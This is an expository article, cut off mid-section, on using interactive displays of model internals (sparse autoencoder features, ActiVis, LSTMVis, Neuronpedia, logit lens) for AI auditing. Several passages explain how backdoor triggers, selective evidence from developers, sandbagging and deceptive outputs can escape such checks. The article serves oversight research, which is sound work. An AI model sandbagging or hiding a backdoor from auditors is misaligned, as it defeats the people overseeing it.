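# Interactive visual analysis of AI models' internals for auditing

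## What an interactive view of a model's internals is, and what an auditor needs from it

In visual analytics, a person reasons about data using interactive displays linked to automated computation. The field grew out of data visualization in the early 2000s, partly to help intelligence analysts who had far more material than they could read. Researchers have since used it to study medical scans, weather records and engine simulations. Applied to an AI model, it shows some of the model's internals, which are its weights and the numbers it computes with them between input and output. It also links the computed numbers to the text or images that produced them.

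People use such displays in a loop, in which the computer counts, groups and ranks the data and the person decides what looks odd. Suppose an engineer is studying the output of an engine simulation. She starts with an overview, such as a histogram of temperatures, and drags the mouse across the hottest bars to select them. A second display, a drawing of the engine, then highlights where those temperatures occurred, in one part of one cylinder. Displays linked in this way are called coordinated views. After looking at that part in detail, she wonders whether the other cylinders overheat too, so she selects the same region in each of them and repeats the process.

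Fewer than a third of the displays in one large survey look inside the AI model they are about. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) classified 542 papers, of which 395 use methods that treat the model as a black box and 165 use methods that depend on the workings of a particular kind of model (some count as both). The survey includes only papers whose techniques aim to increase trust in AI, so it doesn't cover every display of a model. That aim is also a reason for caution, because an auditor needs to find out whether a model deserves trust, not increase it. The survey's categories of intended user are beginners, domain practitioners, developers and AI experts, but not auditors, and 196 of the papers report no evaluation of the display.

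### Activations, features and activating examples

A language model such as Gemma-2-9b, whose weights Google has published, processes the sentence "The derivative is zero" by first splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This example assumes that each word is one token. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the list for "derivative" a little by mixing in information from earlier tokens and adding the output of the layer's neurons, small units that each compute one number from a weighted sum of their inputs. The number, or list of numbers, that any of these parts produces for a given input is its activation. After the last layer, the model uses the list for "zero" to score every candidate for the next token.

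In Gemma-2-9b, the running list for each token has 3,584 unlabeled numbers, so a page of 500 tokens gives about 1.8 million at a single layer. Reading neurons one at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a single concept is often spread over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train afterwards, to rewrite the list in terms that a person might be able to read. For an activation $x$ it computes

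$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b, about three-quarters of the way up. There $x$ has 3,584 entries and $f$ has 16,384, so $W_{enc}$ is a table of 16,384 rows with 3,584 numbers in each. Multiplying a row by $x$ gives a score for how strongly $x$ points in that row's direction. Adding $b_{enc}$ shifts the scores, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, which researchers hope stands for one concept. The second equation turns $f$ back into an approximation of $x$, called $\hat{x}$. Each feature has a column in $W_{dec}$, which is also a direction in the space of activations. The network multiplies each column by the strength of its feature, then adds the results together with the constant $b_{dec}$.

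Training adjusts the four sets of weights to make a loss small, in outline

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f),$$

where $S$ grows with the number or the size of the active features and $\lambda$ sets the price of using them. The first term rewards a good copy and the second rewards a short description. In practice fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input, so here at most about 160 out of 16,384.

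*Gemma Scope* (2024), a large open collection of sparse autoencoders trained on the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU instead of plain ReLU. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$, keeps scores above $\theta$ unchanged and sets scores below it to zero. With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.5 becomes 0, whereas plain ReLU would leave it at 1.5. This may matter to someone reading a display, because the threshold determines whether a weak activation appears at all.

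A sparse autoencoder's features don't come with labels, so a person works out what each one means by reading activating examples, which are passages on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" presumably has to do with mathematics. One that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" presumably has to do with typing errors. The choice of passages matters because the strongest activations alone can show a clear pattern that doesn't hold for weaker ones. Kim and colleagues took 20 passages per feature, five from each quarter of the range of activation strength. Thousands of features are too many for people to interpret this way, so other language models commonly write the labels.

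The engineer's loop works much the same way for features. One display in *DECODE* opens with a histogram of the similarities between features' directions. The user drags a threshold, initially 0.40, and the system suggests pairs of features above it to inspect. Selecting a pair shows both features' activating examples, one set above the other. Features 13143 and 13256, for instance, are both active on tokens that begin with "sta", so the user has to judge whether they are two concepts or one that the sparse autoencoder has split needlessly. The user labels the pair, a classifier learns from the label, and the system updates the list. Pairs below the threshold get a default label without anyone reading them.

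Any part of $x$ missing from $\hat{x}$ belongs to no feature, so an auditor cannot see it in any feature display. A feature that seems to detect a concept reliably may also fail to activate on arbitrary instances of it, where a different feature is active instead. Kim and colleagues count this among the known defects of sparse autoencoders. An auditor who reads only the passages on which a feature is active will not notice these exceptions.

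### Black-box and white-box access

Someone who can only type questions into a chat window can do none of this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of access with terms borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and studies outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in one quantity would change another) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

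They also describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor may run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights. That is probably the realistic setting for an interactive display in an audit, with the model on the company's machines and the auditor at a controlled terminal. Their treatment of grey-box access is a little awkward, because their definition includes looking at neuron activations, yet their table of techniques marks mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour) as unavailable below the de facto white-box level. A viewer that only displays activations could presumably run with less access, but an auditor who wants to change an activation and see what happens to the output needs more than viewing rights.

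They argue against relying on black-box tests partly because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Testers have to guess which inputs are relevant, and they miss faults such as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains some trigger. Another reason is that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

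*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, partly because outputs show how the system would behave. They show this only for the queries the auditor made, but they are still more direct evidence of behavior than any internal display. A feature, for example, is a second network's reconstruction of something the model may be computing. An auditor who finds a worrying feature therefore still needs to find an input on which the model misbehaves, or show that the feature changes what the model does.

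### Exploration beside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audit of an AI developer as a rigorous third-party check of its safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Such an audit covers the whole company, including its governance and hardware. A display of a model's internals can help with one part of the audit, determining whether a particular model has a harmful or undeclared behaviour. Someone other than the analyst will rely on the answer, unlike in exploration, where the analyst looks through a model to form ideas about it with no fixed claim to test.

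| | Exploration | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Open; anything interesting counts | A stated claim; the form and place of a fault are unknown |
| Concealment | Seldom a worry | Possible, by the developer or in the model's behaviour |
| Source of the evidence | The analyst picks the model, data and tools | The audited company supplies much of it |
| "Nothing found" | Look somewhere else | A conclusion with a scope, on which others act |
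| Check by another person | Useful | Necessary, and from the record alone |

An explorer can be satisfied with an unexpected finding, but an auditor starts from a specific claim, such as that a model has no backdoor, without knowing what a counterexample would look like or which layer would hold it. Lookup tools are poorly suited to this work because the auditor doesn't know what to search for. Kim and colleagues argue that systems that begin from a prompt or a concept work well for targeted exploration but poorly for discovering unknown failures in an unsorted mass of features. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature, gives little guidance on which of the thousands to open. Kim and colleagues were writing about defective features rather than a defective model, but the difficulty seems to be the same.

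Statisticians have a similar pair of terms, exploratory and confirmatory analysis, and some of them distrust the division. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, argue that designers have optimized interactive software for easy pattern finding and risk treating the need for flexibility as proof that exploration is "model free". In their account, both kinds of analysis amount to checking data against a model, and a person who spots a pattern in a chart has already compared it with some expectation. They want software that lets the user state the comparison and see it. An auditor could use such software. Suppose a feature is active on twenty passages about passwords. Whether this is suspicious depends on how often a randomly chosen feature from the same model would look equally suspicious, so a display could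 show a handful of random features next to the suspect one. The two activities in the table therefore differ in purpose and obligation, and the same person may do both in an afternoon.

Financial auditing is probably the best guide to dealing with concealment, which it has faced for a long time. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of US public companies. Its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, starts from the observation that people who commit fraud typically hide it by withholding evidence, forging documents or agreeing on a false story, so a procedure that catches errors may miss fraud. The standard's remedies include physical checks, such as counting stock on an unexpected day, opening boxes and making sure that stacks of goods aren't hollow. It also tells auditors to keep the possibility of fraud in mind whatever they believe about management's honesty.

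An auditor of a model can be misled in two ways. The company may withhold evidence or choose what to show, as in any other audit. The model may also behave differently under test, and Brundage and colleagues expect that deceptive outputs and deliberate underperformance on evaluations ("sandbagging") will become more likely as systems grow more capable. Internals offer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. It is harder to say whether they still do when a developer has trained the model's internals to look harmless too.

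An auditor also has to consider who supplies the evidence. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company above evidence that comes only from inside it. Researchers who explore a model seldom need to think about this. Kim and colleagues took their sparse autoencoder's weights and activating examples from Neuronpedia, which is sensible for research. In an audit of an unpublished model, the company might supply the activations, the sparse autoencoder and the text from which the activating examples are drawn, and it could be selective about each. If the text contains no instance of a backdoor's trigger, the feature that responds to the trigger will look dead or harmless. The auditor also needs to know that the model on the screen is the one customers use, and Brundage and colleagues propose statistical signatures for checking this.

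A second person must be able to follow the work. Under the PCAOB's documentation standard, *AS 1215*, the file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the first auditor did, when, how extensively, and with what results. It must also include any information that contradicted the conclusion and identify the items inspected, if only by the rule that selected them, such as every 40th invoice starting from number 452. Interactive displays are bad at this because the clicks, hovers and threshold changes in a session are lost when the window closes. *DECODE* saves a checkpoint at each automatic batch of labels so that a user can go back, but an auditor's log would need much more, including the features the auditor opened, the rule that brought them up, the thresholds in force, and the versions of the model and the sparse autoencoder.

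Most often, the auditor finds nothing. Brundage and colleagues tie the meaning of this result to four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors query the system through an interface for a few weeks. The example conclusion for this level gives the duration, the type of access and the one capability tested, and Brundage and colleagues say that such work cannot detect any intentional concealment. At the second level, auditors get grey-box access and may use internals to investigate sandbagging, but they still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The third level includes white-box access to every model and "comprehensive interpretability research". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level possible in early 2027 at best. Even it would miss extremely sophisticated deception, and only the fourth level aims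 to rule deception out. Financial auditors don't promise certainty either. PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* describes the "reasonable assurance" they must obtain as a high level of assurance, and the fraud standard says that absolute assurance is unattainable.

### How much of the model anyone has seen

A statement that an auditor found nothing among a model's features is worth little without the number of features the auditor looked at. Kim and colleagues report that earlier studies often inspected only about a hundred by hand. Suppose that 5 of the 16,384 features have to do with a fault, and that an auditor opens $n$ of the $N$ features at random. The chance of seeing at least one of the five is

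$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-5}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^5 .$$

With $n = 100$, the chance of seeing at least one of the five features is about 3%. Following the accountant's rule of checking every 40th item would mean opening about 410 features and would raise the chance to 12%. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to open about 7,400 features, or 45% of the total, which would take one person 123 hours at a minute each. A 95% chance of seeing all five requires opening about 16,200, nearly the entire set. These figures are for one layer and a fairly small sparse autoencoder. Kim and colleagues give 262,144 features as the upper end of the usual range. If five features still matter at that size, opening 100 at random gives a 0.2% chance of seeing at least one, and a 95% chance requires opening about 118,000.

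These figures are optimistic because they count a feature as found once it is on the screen. If the auditor recognizes each relevant feature only half of the time, she must open about 14,800 features for a 95% chance of noticing at least one relevant one. If her recognition rate falls below roughly 45%, she cannot reach 95% even by opening every feature. A display that makes a bad feature easier to recognize is therefore as useful as one that lets her get through more features.

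Using a ranking, if one is available, makes more sense than opening features at random. If it makes each of the five features ten times as likely to be among the hundred the auditor opens, her chance of seeing at least one rises from 3% to 27%. But a ranking depends on someone's guess about what faults look like, and a fault that someone has taken care to hide will tend not to match that guess. A ranking also gives no information about the features lower down the list, whereas a random sample gives a little. If an auditor opens 300 features at random, would recognize a bad one, and sees none, she can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the features are bad, which in a set of 16,384 could still be about 160 features.

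## Design studies with the people who build neural networks

In a design study, researchers find out what a group of people needs for its work, build a tool with them, revise it where it doesn't suit them, and report how a few of them used it. Much of the early evidence on displays of neural networks' internals comes from design studies. The method suited the subject because nobody knew in advance what engineers would want to see inside a network.

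In a typical study, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed *ActiVis*, a tool for viewing the activations of Facebook's models. Starting in April 2016, they held design sessions with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists, and revised the tool over a year. The first version showed activations for one input at a time, so users could not compare inputs. The next version allowed comparisons but gave every operation in the model its own block on the screen, and a complex model could have close to a hundred. Engineers doubted that this would work for large models, and they usually cared about only a few layers. The final version therefore shows the map of the model separately from the activations.

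Design studies are good at catching mistakes like these, because the people who will use the tool notice when it doesn't fit their work. But these studies are a poor way to measure how often users miss a fault or report one that isn't there. Calculating the rate of missed faults requires knowing how many faults the model has. Nobody knows this in a design study, because participants usually examine their own models or public data, with no planted faults. Calculating the rate of false findings requires checking every pattern that participants report, which is rare.

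### Comparing single inputs with groups of inputs

ActiVis first shows the model's computation graph, with rectangles for operations and circles for the data that pass between them. The user clicks on a circle to see the activations at that point in a matrix, which has a column for each neuron and a row for each input or group of inputs. Darker cells mean stronger activations. Users can group inputs by almost any property, such as a phrase they contain, their correct label or the model's answer.

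The row for a group shows averages. Let $A$ be a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $S$ be a table with a row for each input and a column for each group, containing 1 where the input belongs to the group and 0 elsewhere. The average activation of neuron $j$ over the $n_g$ inputs in group $g$ is then

$$M_{gj} = \frac{(S^{\top}A)_{gj}}{n_g}.$$

This takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so the method works for very large datasets. ActiVis also draws each displayed input as a dot on a plane beside the matrix, using t-SNE, which is designed to place inputs with similar activations close together. Pointing at a group's row highlights its dots. In their survey *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) warn that t-SNE is sensitive to its settings.

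Kahng and colleagues use an invented user, Susan, to show how the parts work together. Susan has trained a small network to sort questions into six categories. At the last hidden layer, the average rows for the six categories look quite different from one another, which is encouraging, but the dots overlap. A panel of correct and incorrect answers shows that the network often misclassifies questions that ask for a number. Susan adds two correctly classified questions and two misclassified ones to the matrix, and their activations are very different. Many of the misclassified questions begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", and the network has classified them as requests for a description. She then defines a group of all questions that begin this way, and its row looks scattered. She concludes that the network hasn't learned to tell the different kinds of "What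 is" question apart, and she trains new versions that use longer runs of words.

Susan uses the single inputs to form an idea of what has gone wrong, and the group to check whether the problem is general. But this last step is weaker than it looks, because the group mixes "What is" questions that ask for a number with ones that ask for a description. Its average would look mixed even if the network separated the two kinds perfectly. She would learn more from a separate row for each kind. If those rows looked alike, she would have some evidence for her conclusion.

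Averages are a bigger problem for an auditor than for Susan. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the five inputs in a thousand that contain a backdoor's trigger, and 0 on all the others. Its average is 0.05, which would look almost blank. The five inputs might stand out as dots, but only if they are on the screen, and ActiVis displays a sample of about 1,000 inputs by default. If one input in 10,000 sets off a fault, a random sample of that size has about a 10% chance of including one. Users can steer the sample towards inputs they care about. This suits Facebook's engineers, many of whom keep test cases with known answers, but an auditor doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

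ActiVis also saves computing time by recording activations only at the points in the graph that the model's developer has listed, although users can ask for others. This is sensible within one company, but in an audit it would let the audited company decide which layers the auditor sees first.

The evidence from users consists of three one-hour sessions at Facebook, in which each participant explored a model from their own work. Two engineers liked being able to check phrases whose correct classification they knew, such as "Let's take a cab" for a model that detects when someone needs transport. A data scientist noticed that some texts with very different content produced similar activations, and that some neurons were never active. She decided to change the training settings, but Kahng and colleagues don't report whether this improved the model. They do describe an improved ranking model,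 but in another usage scenario with an invented user. Three satisfied users out of three is weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample of Facebook's engineers, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with only 37% of engineers finding the tool useful.

Facebook's decision to put ActiVis on its machine learning platform is better evidence that the tool suited the work there. Developers had to add only three function calls to a model's code to use it. But the paper doesn't report how many people used the tool, and it leaves a long-term study to future work.

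iNNspector, a system from 2024, keeps the separation between a map and the details behind it and extends it in both directions, with views ranging from many models down to single neurons. The upper levels might help an auditor if the company provides earlier versions of a model, because a neuron that changed a lot between two versions is a more promising place to look than one picked at random.

### Groups chosen by an algorithm

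Susan had to think of her "What is" group herself, after reading the misclassified questions. One of the Facebook engineers suggested that the tool could propose interesting groups. *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this, but it doesn't use the model's internals.

Visual Auditor is for models that make predictions from a table, such as whether a person in a census earns more than $50,000 a year. It measures errors with the log loss, which for one person is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1. An existing algorithm, SliceFinder, searches for "slices" with unusually high loss, where a slice is a group of people who share a value in one or more columns of the table. It also considers the slice's size, so that a handful of odd cases doesn't count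 as a bias.

A search may return over a hundred slices. Visual Auditor draws each slice as a circle, with larger circles for slices that contain more people and darker ones for slices on which the model does worse. It puts slices with similar definitions near one another. Another layout draws lines between slices that have many people in common, since a dozen apparent problems may be one problem affecting overlapping groups. Sliders remove small slices or keep only the worst ones, and a switch shows the slices on which the model does unusually well.

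Visual Auditor is a black-box tool that audits a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Everything it shows comes from the data, the correct answers and the model's predictions, so two models that gave the same probabilities would produce the same picture even if their internals differed.

Visual Auditor has one advantage over ActiVis for an auditor, who may not know which group to examine. Munechika and colleagues point out that earlier fairness tools, such as Google's What-If Tool, require users to name the groups that might suffer before they can compare them. SliceFinder removes this requirement, but it searches only for faults of a fixed form. Visual Auditor considers slices defined by at most two columns, to keep them understandable. In a table with 12 columns and five possible values in each, there are 60 slices defined by one column, 1,650 defined by two, and 27,500 defined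 by three. A fault that affects only one of those 27,500 will show up weakly, if at all, in the larger slices that contain it. A backdoor is even harder to find, because the data must include some inputs with the trigger and a column that records it.

Four data scientists and engineers at Fiddler AI each tried Visual Auditor for an hour on one of two public datasets. Fiddler AI also employs four of the tool's seven authors. All four participants found the tool easy to understand. One reported immediately noticing large slices with poor performance, which supports using size and darkness to represent the two quantities. The study did not compare the tool with the plain table of slices that SliceFinder already produces, or test whether participants reached correct conclusions about the model.

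### Groups chosen by the model's own activations

A passage of text has no columns to slice by. One alternative is to group passages that put the model into a similar internal state, which is the idea behind Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*. They worked with recurrent neural networks, which were common in language processing before the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, which it updates at each step:

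$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t,\, h_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is a list of numbers that represents the current word, and $h_t$ is the updated list. LSTMs, the variety LSTMVis is named after, have a more elaborate update that helps them retain information over longer stretches. Strobelt and colleagues call each number in $h_t$ a hidden state, and LSTMVis draws each one as a line that rises and falls along the sentence.

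In LSTMVis, the user first drags the mouse across a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold $\ell$. The tool selects the hidden states that stay at or above $\ell$ for the whole phrase, so raising $\ell$ from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer of them. The user can also require that a state be below $\ell$ on the word just before or after the phrase, which picks out states that switch on and off with the phrase. The implied hypothesis is that the selected states, $S_1$, are related to what the phrase is.

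LSTMVis then looks for other passages with the same pattern. For a passage that runs from word $a$ to word $b$, it collects the states that are on throughout,

$$S_2 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\},$$

and ranks passages by the size of the overlap, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$. In a tie, the passage with the smaller $|S_1 \cup S_2|$ comes first, which means the one with fewer additional states switched on. The 50 best matches appear in a list, and the user can color the words by a known property such as their part of speech. The order of the two rules matters. If the user has selected seven states, a passage with all seven on, along with a hundred others, ranks above a passage with six of the seven on and nothing else.

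Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep, in which digits indicate the current depth. They selected an opening bracket at the fourth level and found several hidden states that were on for passages at that level. Because they had written the language's rules, they knew that the network had to track depth and could tell that the pattern in the display was real.

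Strobelt and colleagues had no such key for news text. Selecting the phrase "a very marked improvement" produced matches that were all noun phrases, although they began with different words, and selecting the beginning of a verb phrase produced mostly verb phrases. This suggests that the network had learned to distinguish the two, although its only task was to predict the next word. The researchers say their tool can't confirm or deny a hypothesis like this, so they computed the set of active states outside the tool for every noun phrase and verb phrase in a grammatically labeled part of the corpus. They then reduced the results to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The two kinds of phrase formed separate clusters.

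An auditor could well divide the work the same way. The display's 50 matches to one well-chosen phrase suggest a pattern, and a calculation over all the phrases shows whether it holds. The calculation doesn't show whether the network uses the distinction when it predicts the next word. To test that, the auditor would have to change the hidden states and see how the predictions change.

LSTMVis also helped to find real faults. A genomics researcher used it on a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer used very few of its states and that another showed artifacts from a badly aligned layer. The case is more convincing than one with planted faults, but nobody had tried to hide these, and he knew the model well enough to recognize that something was wrong. The report of the case also doesn't cover any faults he may have missed.

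The greatest difficulty for an auditor is choosing the first phrase. A common rule in visualization is to give an overview first and let the user zoom in. Strobelt and colleagues tried this with projections and summary statistics of the hidden states, but on large datasets the overviews revealed few interpretable patterns. They therefore built the tool for users who start with a hypothesis, which an auditor may not have, though someone exploring out of curiosity can easily pick one. They also found that more than about 500 hidden states are hard to analyze in one display, and a single layer of Gemma-2-9b has about seven times as many. In text, single hidden states seldom had a clear meaning, apart from a few that tracked quotation marks, brackets or commas.

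LSTMVis provides part of the record that an audit needs. The URL of its demo contains all the settings of an analysis, so another person can open the link and replay it. The link doesn't record the views that the analyst looked at before choosing which one to share.

The public release in June 2016 provided information about use that interviews can't. About 5,600 people visited the website in the first week, and after 300 days about 95 programmers had copied the code to modify it. Only about 10% of users tried the online demonstration, and most of them stayed with the datasets from the explanatory video. Even so, comments from users led the designers to remove markings that people had misunderstood and to add tracks for grammatical labels and the model's predictions.

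### What two surveys counted

Hohman and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with *ActiVis*, list 38 representative works and sort them by who uses them, why, and when. The users are developers, people who apply existing models, and non-experts. Their reasons are to understand models, to debug and improve them, to compare them, and to teach people how they work. The list of reasons doesn't include checking somebody else's model on behalf of a third party. Hohman and colleagues are pleased that many researchers interview AI experts before they build anything, but they note that most papers from the AI side of the field include no user studies. They also worry that tools with many coordinated views may overwhelm the user.

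La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023) selected 67 of 196 papers for *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*. They included only interactive systems that explain what a deep network has learned or why it makes a prediction. They excluded systems that identify bias from metrics alone, so Visual Auditor would presumably not qualify.

| Systems counted by La Rosa and colleagues | Number out of 67 |
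|---|---|
| For people who design new kinds of network | 27 |
| For people who train known kinds of network on new tasks | 30 |
| For end users | 10 |
| User can look but not change anything | 37 |
| User can change the input | 20 |
| User can change the model's internals | 10 |
| Authors report only a usage scenario | 24 |
| Authors report a quantitative user study | 5 |
| Authors publish the source code | 23 |

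They define a usage scenario as a walkthrough of the tool by its own authors, without outside participants. More than a third of the papers rely on usage scenarios alone. Only five measured users' performance or opinions quantitatively. Most of the work would also be hard for others to check, since 42 of the papers come with neither code nor a demonstration.

The ten systems that let users change the internals are the most interesting for an audit, because an auditor who suspects that a group of neurons causes a harmful behaviour can switch them off and see whether the behaviour disappears. Changing the input also helps, and some image tools let the user paint over part of a picture to see whether the prediction changes.

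La Rosa and colleagues call for more of this "what-if" analysis, on both inputs and internals, and for more confirmatory analysis to complement the exploration that nearly every system supports. They count only six systems that support verification as well as exploration, but elsewhere they say that all 20 systems with editable inputs support hypothesis testing. These figures are hard to reconcile. The lower one may be fairer, because letting users change an input doesn't by itself give them a stated hypothesis, a comparison or a record of the outcome. They also want benchmarks with defined data and tasks so that researchers can compare systems. At present, a prospective user has no way to choose between two tools that each come with a favorable case study.

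They also found that interactive systems to explain a type of network were published a median of four years after the network itself, though for transformers the gap was two years. This delay matters to anyone who has to audit a new model.

### What later tools kept

The networks in these early studies are now mostly of historical interest, but several of the studies' ideas are still used. La Rosa and colleagues sort users into the three roles that the LSTMVis team had worked out from its meetings with practitioners. Their survey also describes exBERT, which applies a search much like LSTMVis's to transformers. A user can pick a word and find others that the model represents similarly. *DECODE* keeps the linked displays, the adjustable threshold and the use of matching passages as explanations.

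Later tools mostly display something other than individual hidden states. Single states meant so little that a user of LSTMVis had to start from a phrase and assemble a meaningful group of them by hand. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate groups as features, so an auditor who uses one no longer needs to start from a phrase.

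## Feature browsers and attribution graphs for large language models

People who look inside large language models today mostly use two kinds of display. A feature browser has a page for each feature, showing what the feature responds to. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to a single answer, and through which other features. Most of the evidence for both comes from researchers using tools they built themselves. These researchers report more numbers than the earlier design studies did, but mostly to measure how closely a display matches the model. Only a few studies, with expert participants, have measured how well people make judgments using such a display.

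### One page in a feature browser

Users of Neuronpedia can search about 50 million features and similar directions from various models. One feature's page has the label "documentation links and related topics" and lists tokens under the headings "negative logits" and "positive logits". A logit is the score a model gives a candidate for the next token before converting the scores to probabilities. When this feature is active, it directly lowers the scores of tokens such as "official" and "documentation" and raises those of "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". The page also gives an activation density of 0.006%, which means the feature is active on about one token in 16,700.

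The feature's direct effect is to make the model less likely to write "documentation", though someone who read only the label would probably expect the reverse. Perhaps the feature is active just after a text has mentioned some documentation, when the title of a section is likely to follow. A user can check this guess against the activating examples on the feature page. A page on Neuronpedia can also include a field for testing the feature on the user's own text. The user could type a sentence that mentions documentation in passing and see whether the feature is active. The page can also include a control for steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text.

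An auditor needs the technical settings on a page, though they are easy to skip. One Neuronpedia page, for example, lists a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on activations from layer 12, and the text collection that the examples come from. Each page has its own link, and users can save pages to shared lists, which helps keep a record of what someone viewed.

### Searching by label

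Neuronpedia lets users search for features by description or by passage. A description search returns features whose labels have a similar meaning. A passage search runs the text through a model and returns the features most active on it. An auditor who is worried about a topic, such as stolen passwords, but has no suspicious text to submit will search by description, so her results depend on the labels.

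One labeling method on Neuronpedia gives a language model the 24 tokens around the strongest activation in each example, along with the ten tokens that the feature promotes most. The method sometimes fails completely. One recent label consists of the model's own working notes, including a copy of its input data and a reminder to be concise, so no sensible search would find that feature.

Other errors are harder to spot. The layer-12 feature above promotes "density", "denso", "密度" and "ρ", so it seems to relate to density in several languages. Another feature on Neuronpedia promotes "DEN", "Denison", "denial" and "densities", which share only their spelling. A labeling model that gave too much weight to "densities" could label this a density feature too. A search for density would then return both features, and a search for spelling patterns would miss the second.

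Even careful researchers can mislabel features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic labeled features that a model uses for addition, where they could check each label against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From the activating examples alone, they had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when the correct label was "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They suspect that labels are much worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A user who stops searching after finding one "during" feature may therefore miss others.

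A label can also miss a backdoor's trigger by chance, even if nobody has chosen the text selectively. The examples on the spelling feature's page come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. If the trigger occurs at random, on average once in ten million tokens, a sample of this size has a 62% chance of not containing it. Searching by passage doesn't rely on the labels, but the auditor would have to include the trigger in the passage.

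### Predictions layer by layer

The lists of promoted tokens come from multiplying a feature's direction by the table that a model uses to score next tokens. The same multiplication works on the model's whole running list for a token, at any layer, and gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. This is the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist applied to GPT-2 in 2020. For a running list $x$ it computes

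$$P(\text{token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,W\right),$$

where $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ is the square root of the average squared entry of $x$, $W$ has a column for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, built a display around this idea. Its main view is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the most probable token, in a darker color if the probability is higher. In many models the output table doesn't suit the early layers, whose lists are still close to the ones that the model uses to represent its input tokens. InTraVisTo therefore mixes the two tables according to depth:

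$$W^{(l)} = \left(1-\tfrac{l}{L}\right)W_{in}^{\top} + \tfrac{l}{L}\,W_{out}.$$

At layer 8 of 32, for instance, the mixture is three-quarters input table. Unlike the tuned lens, which trains a separate correction for each layer, InTraVisTo needs no extra training, so an auditor doesn't have to accept a second network from the company. However, a cell can only show single tokens, and many cells in the lower rows contain fragments such as "widet" and "uto".

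Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a mistake by a version of Mistral 7B. Asked to reverse the digits of 13843234, the model answered 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the column for the first wrong digit, the neurons' output in the fourth-last layer decodes to "8", the correct digit, but the running list stays at "3". A flow diagram gives that layer's neurons 1.7% of the total flow, while the other parts of the layer have at least 1.8%. Brunello and colleagues conclude that the model probably computed the right digit and then lost it. To test this, they used the display to replace the "3" in the running list with an "8". The model then wrote 432348313, with the two digits in the right order but an extra 3 at the end.

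Injecting the 8 is a weak test of their explanation, because adding an 8 to the list shortly before the model chooses a digit would probably produce an 8 whatever had caused the error. The flow percentages don't help much either, because they compare the sizes of the lists that different parts of the model add, and a small addition can matter more than a large one if it points in the right direction. Still, the grid led to a specific hypothesis within a few clicks, which is useful for exploration. Brunello and colleagues report no user tests.

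### How researchers build an attribution graph

A feature page describes one feature at a time, and the logit lens shows where a prediction changes but not which features changed it. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps between input and output. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method and try it on a small 18-layer model, and Anthropic applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper.

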